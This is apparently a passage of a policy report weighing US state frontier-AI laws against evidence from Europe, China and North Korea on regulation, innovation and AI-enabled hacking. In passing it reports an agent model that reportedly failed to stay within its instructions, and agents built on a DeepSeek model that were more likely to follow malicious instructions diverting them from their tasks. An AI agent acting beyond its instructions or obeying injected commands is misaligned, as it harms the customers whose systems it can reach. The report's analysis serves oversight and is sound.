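For models that act on their own, safety and usefulness overlap. A customer who gives an agent access to company systems needs it to stay within its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly failed to do this, so OpenAI couldn't sell it, whatever its other abilities.

### Three state laws and a patchwork

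Lawyers disagree about whether the new state laws conflict in ways that burden developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the Illinois act adds to "an emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and thinks they have in effect created a national standard.

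Frontier developers can meet the main duties in each of these laws without breaking the others. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. One framework and one set of test results can satisfy all three states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois based much of its act on the other two. Utah's failed HB 286 also used the same compute and revenue thresholds.

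State requirements still overlap in places. New York requires an ownership statement every two years, while Illinois requires one every year, along with computer-readable risk summaries. Each state also charges developers for its own supervision. These costs are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, but they would matter more if dozens of states set up their own offices or a second state required audits to a different standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Peters praises the act for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork". That is a sensible precaution, though frontier developers don't face such a patchwork yet.

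### Colorado and the cost to users

The case against state rules is stronger for companies that use AI than for those that build frontier models. Under Colorado's 2024 act, which Alexander treats as the more worrying kind of law, a business that used AI to help choose between job applicants had to check for discrimination every year, tell applicants it was using AI, and let those it rejected appeal.

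A law on businesses that use AI can cost far more in total than a law on developers, because it applies to many more organisations. Suppose six frontier developers each spend $25 million a year on compliance, for a total of $150 million. If a million businesses each spend $5,000 a year on assessments and notices, the total is $5 billion, or about 33 times as much. Some small businesses may also expect to gain less than $5,000 a year from the software and so not buy it, a loss that isn't counted as a compliance cost. Alexander adds that users might all choose one big supplier whose product their lawyers consider safe. Slow adoption also hurts the United States in applications, where China competes best.

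Colorado's experience doesn't show how large these costs would have been, because the state postponed the act until June 2026 and replaced it before it took effect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, but no court had ruled when Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The new law relies on notices, and EPIC, a privacy group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado therefore gave up some protection against unfair decisions in return for savings that nobody had measured. Replacing the act does suggest that a state can correct a rule it comes to see as too burdensome.

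The largest figure in this debate also concerns users more than developers. In November 2025 CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects from faster adoption of AI. Federal taxes equal roughly 17% of US economic output, so raising that much revenue would take about $3.3 trillion in extra output over ten years, a little under 1% of the total.

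Wagener's estimate is possible if state laws hold AI adoption back a great deal and AI makes its users much more productive, but both assumptions come from CCIA, which wants preemption. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, and laws like SB 53 are a tiny part of that total. His estimate is therefore better read as a rough upper guess at what Americans might lose if states regulated the use of AI badly, and it is of almost no use for judging what it costs to oversee a frontier developer.

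As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would do little to prevent that loss. It would limit state rules on developers, where existing laws are already similar on most points, but still let states regulate the businesses, schools and hospitals that use AI.

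## What regulation did to innovation in other industries, in Europe and in China

The first state safety law for frontier developers took effect less than a year ago, so much of the evidence on both sides of the debate comes from elsewhere. Opponents of oversight usually mention Europe, which regulates technology heavily and has few leading AI companies. Supporters often mention environmental law, which seems to have pushed some companies to invent things.

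### Rules that pay for themselves

In 1991 the business economist Michael Porter suggested that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. He and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that pollution is often wasted material, so a company that has to cut it may discover a cheaper way of working. Suppose a rule costs a factory $1 million a year, but its engineers respond with a process that saves $400,000 worth of solvent a year. The net cost of the rule is $600,000 a year. If the process saved $1.2 million a year, the factory would be better off with the rule.

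Economists call this idea the Porter hypothesis and test three versions of it. The weak version is that rules lead companies to innovate, as the factory does in both cases. The strong version is that the innovation more than repays the cost of the rule, which happens only in the second case. The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a target and let companies choose how to meet it, encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a particular technology.

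The obvious objection to the strong version is that a company already wants to save money, so it should have found the cheaper process without being forced to. Porter answered that managers have limited time and overlook things. They surely do, but they would have to overlook a great deal for regulation to regularly pay for itself.

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the research and found strong evidence for the weak version. For instance, companies in the European Union's carbon market increased their low-carbon innovation by 30% compared with similar companies outside it. The review found little support for the strong version. Some of the new innovation also replaced other innovation, as when carmakers' patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars came almost entirely at the expense of patents on combustion engines.

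The same review suggests that the costs of regulation are usually modest. In the largest study of American factories, polluting plants in strictly regulated counties lost 4.8% of their productivity, nearly all of it in the first year. Regulation usually affected trade, jobs and the location of factories much less than transport costs or the quality of local workers did. Its effects were larger in a few industries that use a lot of energy, such as steel and cement.

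Later reviews agree about the weak version but not about the other two. *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) examined 84 highly cited papers and found that researchers mostly confirmed the weak version and rejected the strong and narrow ones much more often. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, a review of 1,035 publications, reports that the narrow version has consistent support and that the strong one depends on context. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 58 papers, also supports the narrow version.

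The best case for the strong version comes from studies of whole countries. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect, but positive effects were more likely for countries and regions than for companies and industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version, since a rule can hurt the companies it covers and still help others that sell cleaner technology. However, rich countries tend to have both strict environmental rules and a lot of innovation, which makes the effect of the rules harder to identify in country-level studies. Because the most common result was no significant effect, the estimates are better evidence that environmental rules did little harm than that they paid for themselves.

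Abiri makes the stronger claim that well-designed regulation "often enhances rather than hinders technological progress" and that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD. Tesla did earn a lot of money by selling emissions credits to other carmakers. But it also got a $465 million federal loan, and BYD benefited from Chinese subsidies for electric cars.

The weak version probably applies to AI. If developers have to reduce dangerous risks, they will pay for better tests, security and monitoring. Anthropic made its safety filter far cheaper to run within a year, which shows how quickly such tools can improve, although no law required it to. The strong version is less likely to apply. A factory that wastes less solvent saves its own money, but a developer that stops its model from helping terrorists mostly protects other people. Supporters of oversight should therefore argue that it costs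 little and prevents harm, not that it will pay for itself.

### French companies that stop at 49 workers

The strongest evidence that regulation reduces innovation comes from French labour law. When a French company reaches 50 employees, it has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and take on other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used tax and patent records from 1994 to 2007 to study how this threshold affected 182,347 companies that had between 10 and 100 workers when they entered the data.

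Larger companies are generally more likely to have patents, but in France the share with patents drops suddenly just below 50 workers, possibly because companies avoid innovations that would make them grow past that threshold. The researchers estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits. Suppose a company with 49 workers makes a profit of €1 million, and a new product would raise this by 2% but require a 50th worker. The equivalent of a 2.6% tax on its whole profit would leave the company with about €993,000, which is less than it makes without the new product.

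The drop alone doesn't prove that the rules were responsible, because companies with 49 workers might differ from others in other ways. The researchers therefore looked at how companies responded when foreign demand for their exports grew. Most patented more, but those with 45 to 49 workers responded much less. The test is convincing because a French company has little control over how many cars or machines people in other countries buy.

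Aghion and colleagues estimate, using a model of the whole economy, that the rules reduced French innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. If safety laws slowed American AI developers by the same percentage, the developers would lose about 21 days of progress a year. If China otherwise matched the American pace, it would then need about ten years to close a seven-month gap.

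There is little reason to expect the same percentage for AI, though. In the researchers' model, the rules discourage companies just below the threshold the most, but larger companies account for most of the 5.7%. They innovate less because the rules work like a tax on the profit from each new product. The cost of a safety framework or an audit rises much less with a developer's profits, so it discourages a large developer less. The sample also leaves out the largest French companies. A developer just below the revenue limit in the American state laws might put off growing, but OpenAI would have to give up most of its customers to get below that limit, and it won't do that to avoid writing a safety report.

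Aghion and colleagues also found that the rules reduced only incremental patents, not radical ones. A company that will cross the threshold anyway wants an innovation big enough to outweigh the burden of the rules. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because many small improvements can add up to a large one. They also cite an earlier study of multinational companies that found the opposite pattern when it compared countries with weaker and stronger job protection.

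### Europe's privacy law, investors and apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a closer comparison because it regulates digital companies. The EU passed it in 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use people's personal data, and they must let people see, correct and delete it. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

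Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared investment in European and American start-ups before and after the law. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), monthly European deals fell by 26.1% relative to American deals. The fall was about 31% for data-heavy companies and 34% for early-stage deals.

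The 26% is a fall relative to the United States, so European deals may have fallen by less. If Europe had 100 deals a month before and after the law, while the United States went from 100 to 135, the relative fall would also be 26%. And if the GDPR led an investor to choose a start-up in Boston over one in Berlin, this method would count the choice twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for America. But European deals also fell relative to those in the rest of the world, and most of the change came when enforcement began, so the GDPR probably did reduce investment in Europe.

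Foreign investors seem to have reacted most. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that European deals led by Americans fell by 20.6% relative to American deals. Deals led by Europeans fell by 13%, though this drop could be due to chance. Americans also became more likely to invest alongside a European partner. One likely reason is that nobody yet knew exactly how to comply with the law, and local investors were better able to find out. These results contradict Abiri's statement that investment flows towards regulated markets, at least for a broad new law whose meaning was unclear.

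The GDPR seems to have had an even larger effect on apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that the number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40%, so the loss was not limited to useless apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually be 32% lower than without the law, not counting the value of better privacy.

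Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they could find hardly any apps unaffected by the GDPR for comparison, because the law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based. Other changes in the app market could therefore explain part of the fall. They also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs. That share is well below a third, but the survey missed developers who had already given up.

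A small app can disappear because of a cost that a large company would barely notice. If an app earns $2,000 a year and its developer needs $3,000 of legal advice, the developer will withdraw it. A company that raises billions of dollars to train AI models won't leave the market over a bill that size, and it doesn't depend on early-stage venture deals.

The GDPR studies are more relevant to start-ups that build products on top of frontier models. They also suggest that oversight should be clear from the start and exempt small companies. The American frontier laws mostly exempt small companies, but they leave officials and courts to interpret words such as "reasonable", so investors may still face some of the uncertainty that followed the GDPR.

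### Why Europe has few leading AI companies

Europe's best-known developer of large language models, Mistral, is much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. People who blame regulation for Europe's weakness in AI can point to the GDPR studies and to recent actions by regulators and companies. Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023. Meta said in 2024 that it would keep a new model out of the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of other large European companies in asking the EU to pause its AI Act for two years.

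Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks other causes matter more. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she names four: weak capital markets, a fragmented European market, harsh bankruptcy laws together with a fear of failure, and less success in attracting talented migrants.

The evidence on capital is the strongest. Jia and colleagues report that venture investment averaged 0.2% of economic output in the EU over the past decade, compared with 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. If the GDPR had reduced all European venture investment by 26% and Europe could undo the entire effect, investment would rise from 0.2% to about 0.27% of output, still well under half the American share. This comparison is rough, because the 0.2% includes several years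 before the GDPR, but it shows that the privacy law leaves most of the gap unexplained.

Capital also helps explain why Europe didn't keep one of its best AI companies. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and sold itself to Google in 2014, when Britain was still in the EU and four years before the GDPR took effect. Google could pay for far more computing power than any European buyer was likely to offer.

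A European start-up also has to deal with 27 national systems of tax, company law and employment law, as well as many languages. This explanation overlaps with the one Bradford rejects, since many of the barriers are regulations. But the remedy would often be one common rule instead of no rule, and creating one was among the purposes of the GDPR. Companies may also avoid risky projects that could end in layoffs if labour law makes firing people expensive, as it does in parts of Europe. So labour law could hold back European technology even if safety tests for AI would not.

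Bankruptcy law affects who is willing to start a company. An American can often clear personal debts within months of filing for bankruptcy, while Europeans have traditionally had to wait years. An EU directive of 2019 told member states to let honest entrepreneurs clear their debts within three years. As for migration, the National Foundation for American Policy found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 319 of the 582 American start-ups worth at least $1 billion in 2022. The United States would have lost a lot without those founders, but it doesn't follow that they would have succeeded in Europe or that they avoided Europe because of its visa rules.

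The timing also supports Bradford's argument. Amazon, Google and Facebook all started more than a decade before the GDPR, and no European company matched them in those years. Europe did already have privacy rules, though weaker than the GDPR, and Jia and colleagues cite research showing that these made online advertising less effective, so regulation may have mattered a little even then. Bradford shows that Europe would probably trail without its digital laws, but she can't show how much each cause contributes. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, blamed both weak venture investment and the regulatory burden on young companies in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

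### The AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act can explain very little of Europe's current position, because most of the Act is too new. Its duties for general-purpose models, including safety assessments of the most powerful ones, began in August 2025, when European developers were already far behind. These duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, so they are unlikely to be why European companies are losing. They may still weigh more on European companies, which depend more on European customers and can't simply leave the market.

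The act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an EU amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, starting on December 2, 2026.

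Critics of regulation can reasonably take the delay as an admission that the high-risk rules were too burdensome to introduce on time. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. But the postponed rules, like the Colorado act that never took effect, mainly concern particular uses of AI, so the delay is weak evidence about the cost of overseeing frontier developers. It also might not help investment much. Companies get more time, but they have to wait longer to find out what the rules will mean in practice, and uncertainty was likely one reason investors avoided Europe after the GDPR.

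### What China requires

China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, more than two years before California's frontier AI law took effect. Some Americans who oppose oversight wrongly assume that China is racing ahead with no regulation.

Seven Chinese agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine state power or national unity. They must also use lawful training data, take steps against discrimination, protect personal information and stop illegal content when they find it. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.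 In practice, a company needs approval before it can release a chatbot to the public.

A technical standard from February 2024 indicates what the assessment involves. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, draws 1,000 at random and checks the model's answers. At least 90% must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. Seventeen of the 31 risks concern political and other banned content or discrimination. Most of the rest are commercial wrongs, such as stealing trade secrets, and violations of people's rights, such as privacy.

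These tests are real oversight, but they are not designed to check whether a model can escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their tasks. CAISI has an interest in American success, but its result still shows that a model can meet China's political requirements and be easy to misuse.

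The other main rules deal with different problems:

| Rule | Start | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Binding | Banned content, data and users' rights |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding | Telling people when AI made something |
| Rules on human-like services | July 2026 | Binding | Effects of AI companions on their users |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, now version 3.0 | Guidance | A wide range of risks, including loss of control |

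The labelling measures require providers to add visible or audible labels where people could be misled, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The rules on human-like services cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and form emotional relationships with users. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users after two hours that they were talking to a machine, and to have a human take over if a user talked about suicide.

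The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to addressing American concerns about frontier models. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, warned that people could lose control of advanced AI and that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it recommended measures against these dangers. Like Version 2.0, Version 3.0 is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

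The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but China hasn't passed one. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks but don't set out detailed duties for frontier developers. None of the binding rules in the table requires a developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, as California does.

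So China is stricter than the United States about letting the public use a chatbot, and less strict about the dangers that American frontier laws address. Americans who say that Chinese developers face lighter safety oversight have a point, but those developers are still regulated.

### How much the rules slow Chinese developers

The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model, or use it for its own research, without waiting for approval. This is probably the main reason the approval process hasn't stopped China's developers from staying within months of the frontier.

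But the process can delay public release. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until August 31, shortly after the measures took effect. Some of the wait may have had other causes, such as a lack of chips, and Baidu kept improving the model and let invited users try it in the meantime. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (July 2024) that one company in Hangzhou failed its first assessment without a clear explanation and needed months to pass.

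Approvals then became much more common. China had approved 117 generative AI models by April 2024, and the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 registered services by the end of that year. The process therefore isn't a ban, but these totals don't measure how long a typical company waits, since a regulator could approve hundreds of services a year and still take six months over each.

Rules can also burden companies without visibly delaying them. If DeepSeek used Claude to produce harmless answers to politically sensitive questions, as Anthropic alleges, its engineers spent time on censorship that they could have spent on something else. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents before the new rules began, which lost them a product but probably not much research.

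Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, thinks the strict wording of the rules is misleading. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she describes China's approach as strategically lenient. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has good reasons not to burden them. The drafting of the 2023 measures fits her view. An early draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, whereas the final version calls for effective steps to improve it.

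Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. That supports part of the argument from rivalry, because it means Beijing does hold back some oversight to help its industry. But she also warns that regulators may react too late to prevent accidents. Leniency can also end suddenly, as it did in 2020, when China cracked down on internet giants it had tolerated for years. Abiri cites an earlier article in which Zhang argued that Beijing used the crackdown to push these companies towards technologies such as AI and driverless cars. A developer in China may therefore have fewer safety duties than one in California but more uncertainty about what its government will do.

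### What three cases can show

The United States, the EU and China differ in compute, capital, universities, political systems and access to foreign talent, as well as in their rules. With only three cases and so many differences, a comparison won't show whether regulation, capital or bankruptcy law explains Europe's weakness.

Causation may also run the other way, with Europe regulating AI more heavily partly because it is behind. A country with few large AI companies gives up less by regulating them, and those companies have less influence over its politicians. Aghion and colleagues mention a similar problem with labour law, which more innovative countries may be less likely to tighten.

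China requires approval before AI models are released to the public, and its best models are about seven months behind the best American ones, so a country can have this kind of licensing and a strong AI industry. Japan passed an AI law without penalties in 2025 and has no frontier developer, so light rules alone don't create one. But nobody knows whether China would be closer to the United States without its approval process, and its experience doesn't show what would happen if a government required approval for training as well as release.

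Studies within one country are more reliable, because they hold much more constant. Aghion and colleagues could compare companies just below the French threshold with thousands of others in the same economy. Only about a dozen companies train frontier models, far too few for that method. Researchers could instead compare how often developers release models before and after a rule begins, for example when audits start in Illinois in 2028. The pace of AI progress varies so much that researchers wouldn't notice a delay of a few days, but they would probably notice one of several months.

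## North Korea's AI and what American oversight has to do with it

North Korea has no known AI developer anywhere near the frontier. To outpace the United States, it would have to train better models than American companies do, or get so much more out of weaker models that the difference in quality stopped mattering. Its shortages make training better models unrealistic for the foreseeable future. But its hackers already profit from models that other countries build.

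### What North Korea has to build with

The political scientist Kim Sang-bae of Seoul National University writes in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that the country lacks the advanced chips, data and electricity to develop cutting-edge models. It reportedly uses older server chips, consumer graphics cards and phone processors instead. In 2025, the director of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang called sanctions a major barrier to technological exchange, according to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia*. His institute sends researchers to Russia, but Russia imports its advanced chips and can't supply them to North Korea, as a former South Korean diplomat points out in RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию*.

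Money is less of an obstacle for North Korea than one might expect. Its hackers have stolen about $7.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2026, by one estimate. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would cost less than 1% of that, if anyone would sell them to Pyongyang. But V3 is two years old, and the lower of Scott Alexander's guesses for the cost of training GPT-6 was $25 billion, more than three times what the hackers stole.

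Electricity is a harder limit. By South Korean estimates, the North generates roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of just under 3 gigawatts for the whole country. A one-gigawatt data centre, like those American companies are building, would use about a third of that power.

North Korea has trained AI researchers for decades, but they publish very little abroad. Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* counts 161 North Korean AI publications from 2017 to 2023, compared with about 511,000 American and 860,000 Chinese ones. The count is too low because it leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, but even a hundred times as many papers would be only about 3% of the American total. Some of the papers had co-authors in China, Europe and the United States, although a 2016 UN resolution prohibits scientific cooperation with North Korea.

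In October 2026 Kim Il Sung University showed its first chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, under a banner describing it as generative AI in "our style", a phrase that usually means home-grown. According to CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT po severokorejsku*, the research group 38 North thinks the developers probably adapted a foreign open-weight model. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* suggests it was Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Outsiders have seen the chatbot only on state television, so they can't be sure.

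The rest of the evidence is just as thin. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) warns that secrecy and sanctions make North Korean AI extremely hard to assess, and 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) says it is uncertain how much talent and technology the country gets from abroad. A UN panel used to monitor the sanctions, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024, and eleven countries including the United States now publish their own reports. North Korea could conceivably hide a few thousand smuggled chips, but it could hardly hide a frontier data centre, which would need a large share of the country's power and show up on satellite images.

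### Fraud and theft with other people's models

North Korean hackers took up AI quickly. In January 2024 South Korea's spy agency said they had used it to look for targets, but apparently not yet in attacks, according to Lincoln Daily News' *North Korea's AI development raises concerns, report says*. In October 2026 Microsoft reported that eight North Korean groups were using AI, three throughout their work. Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026) relays Microsoft's findings that one group made more than 100 PDF files to trick South Koreans, dozens of them within minutes, and that another posed as recruiters from three fake companies in five days. Microsoft added that people still direct these operations.

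AI seems to help North Korea's less skilled hackers most. The security company Expel described a North Korean group that used ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor to write malicious software. The group got data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets holding up to $12 million, though Expel couldn't confirm that the group emptied them all. Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, says that few of the IT workers North Korea sends abroad have strong technical skills, and that AI lets the others run successful campaigns. AI had made less visible difference to harder work as of March 2026, when a Microsoft analyst said he didn't know of any North Korean groups using AI to research software vulnerabilities, in The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 3.11.26* (2026).

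Thousands of North Koreans also work remotely for foreign companies under false identities and send their pay home. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that such workers used Claude to invent professional backgrounds and pass programming tests. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one worker who copied the live subtitles of a job interview into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in hiring him for AI development that same day. The case comes from one investigator's unpublished analysis, so others can't check how typical it is.

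Cryptocurrency theft brings in far more. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, which sells software for tracing stolen cryptocurrency, estimates the thefts at $7.4 billion in 2026 up to October 30. About $6.36 billion of that was taken from one exchange, Binance, on October 29. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it. Trump told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI*. Companies froze nearly $2.7 billion of the money, so the thieves can't spend all of it.

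No public evidence shows that AI made the Binance theft possible. The exchange first said that the attacker may have got in through an engineer's laptop, and later found further breaches, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The annual totals are a poor guide to what AI contributes, because a single theft can multiply them. Chainalysis, another tracing company, put the 2025 total at just over $2 billion, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, so the total more than tripled in 2026. It would have halved without the Binance theft, but leaving out each year's largest theft, it doubled.

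### Drones and missiles

North Korean state media said in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of suicide drones equipped with AI. In May 2026 they claimed that the country's cruise missiles used AI for guidance. South Korea's military had detected the launches, which confirms that the missiles were fired but not that they used AI. Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site, quotes a South Korean military expert who thinks the AI helps to identify the target and steer the missile. Researchers at another South Korean institute think North Korea added automatic target locking to its existing navigation.

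In October 2026 North Korea held further demonstrations, which Kim Sang-bae says involved small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. A film of a drone hitting a target can't show whether software or a person off camera chose the target. Foreign analysts would learn more from wreckage or intercepted signals.

Some independent evidence suggests that North Korean researchers work on the problem. Albeu's *Koreja e Veriut nxjerr chatbotin e parë me AI*, relaying Radio Free Asia, reports that a university in Pyongyang presented a study at a Russian conference in June on spotting small objects in aerial images in real time. This ability is useful for a drone, but a working weapon also has to cope with smoke, jamming and decoys. 38 North described some of the military projects as early-stage.

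Even if true, the claims have little to do with frontier models. A drone needs a small model that recognises vehicles or buildings and runs on a cheap chip. North Korea could build such a model from published research, whether or not OpenAI is audited.

### A frontier rival and a state that borrows

The usual argument from rivalry doesn't work for North Korea. China competes to build the best models, so it could in principle pass American developers if they stopped for long enough. North Korea is close to the pure copier described earlier, so it benefits when useful AI spreads, whoever builds it, and wouldn't overtake American developers even if they stopped. If American progress slowed, North Korean hackers would probably get better tools later.

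North Korea can use a model that it could never train. Stored at one byte each, DeepSeek V4's 1.6 trillion parameters would fit in the memory of about 20 Nvidia H100 chips. Those 20 chips would need almost 400 years to complete a training run large enough to come under the new US state laws. A stolen frontier model would therefore be very valuable to North Korea, although there is no public evidence that it has stolen one.

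### Which checks would make a difference

Publishing a safety plan does almost nothing to stop North Korean hackers. Defenders of disclosure rules should rely on other arguments, such as that a published plan may help the public judge its developer.

Customer checks are more useful. If a developer has to identify its customers, as a bank does, North Koreans need stolen identities or middlemen to get accounts, and they are good at getting both. According to 38 North, North Korean workers were fooling the photo checks on other websites before they began to use deepfakes. Identity checks would therefore slow them down but not keep them all out.

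Developers can also watch how customers use a model. Someone who enters interview questions all day under several names, or requests dozens of personalised emails to strangers, looks suspicious even if their passport seems real. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) reports that OpenAI had banned North Korean accounts by February 2025. A banned user can move to a competitor, though, so monitoring would work better if companies had to warn each other. California's law does little about this kind of misuse because it counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and people still direct North Korea's attacks.

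Protecting a model's weights (its parameters) matters most, because a thief who has them can run the model without being screened as a customer or monitored. The new state laws require large developers to describe how they protect their weights, and an auditor could check whether the description is true. Developers also need to know whom they hire. 38 North reports that some North Korean workers look for jobs at AI companies and that some have permission from their superiors to steal their employers' technology. Checking applicants' identities and limiting what new staff can access would take almost no time away from research.

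### Models that anyone can download

These checks don't work on open-weight models. Two North Korean groups now use ARTEX, a free program of Chinese origin in which AI agents plan and carry out break-ins, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). ARTEX can run on almost any language model, including open-weight models stripped of their safeguards. No single AI company can therefore block it or see everything it does, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026).

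An American law could require American companies to test open-weight models before publishing them. Testing matters more for these models than for closed ones because nobody can recall the files once they are published. But North Korea could still download Chinese models such as Qwen.

Oversight of closed models still helps, because open-weight models are weaker. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report puts them seven months behind closed models at orchestrating attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). If customer checks and weight security worked perfectly, North Korean hackers would get each new ability about seven months late. That delay would give companies time to fix the flaws the newest models can find.

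### Whether defenders need faster progress

Someone who wants fewer rules can reply that defenders need those models too. North Korean hackers will keep using whatever they can download, regardless of what Congress decides. If oversight delays the best American models, banks and hospitals will have worse tools for finding flaws and spotting intruders, while the attackers' tools keep improving. In its report, Microsoft expects attackers to benefit from AI before defenders do, which supports part of this argument. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine 3rd in world for recorded cyberattacks*, a manager at the company says that security teams "need AI on their side to restore the balance". Microsoft sells such tools, but the point is reasonable.

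However, a better model helps defenders only if it speeds up repairs enough to offset the additional flaws it finds. Microsoft expects known but unrepaired flaws to pile up for years, because companies repair them more slowly than AI finds them. Suppose AI finds 100 flaws a month and companies repair 60, so the backlog grows by 40 a month. If a better model finds 200 and helps companies repair 90, the backlog grows by 110, and attackers with a similar model can find the same flaws.

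Many organisations also haven't adopted the AI security tools already available to them, and many of their weaknesses predate AI. Microsoft's testers say that most of what they exploit in companies' login and access systems "has nothing to do with AI", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*. They blame companies for giving accounts too much permanent access, which a company can fix without a new model. Ordinary monitoring can also detect ARTEX for now, because the program uses known techniques and generates a lot of detectable activity, though later tools may be stealthier.

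With a seven-month lead over open-weight models, defenders could wait 30 days for a safety test and still have better tools than attackers who rely on downloaded models. A one-year pause could erase that lead if open-weight developers kept up their pace. Developers can reduce even the short delay by giving trusted security teams a new model while testing continues, though they would need good customer checks to know whom to trust.

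## Whether oversight strengthens or weakens national security

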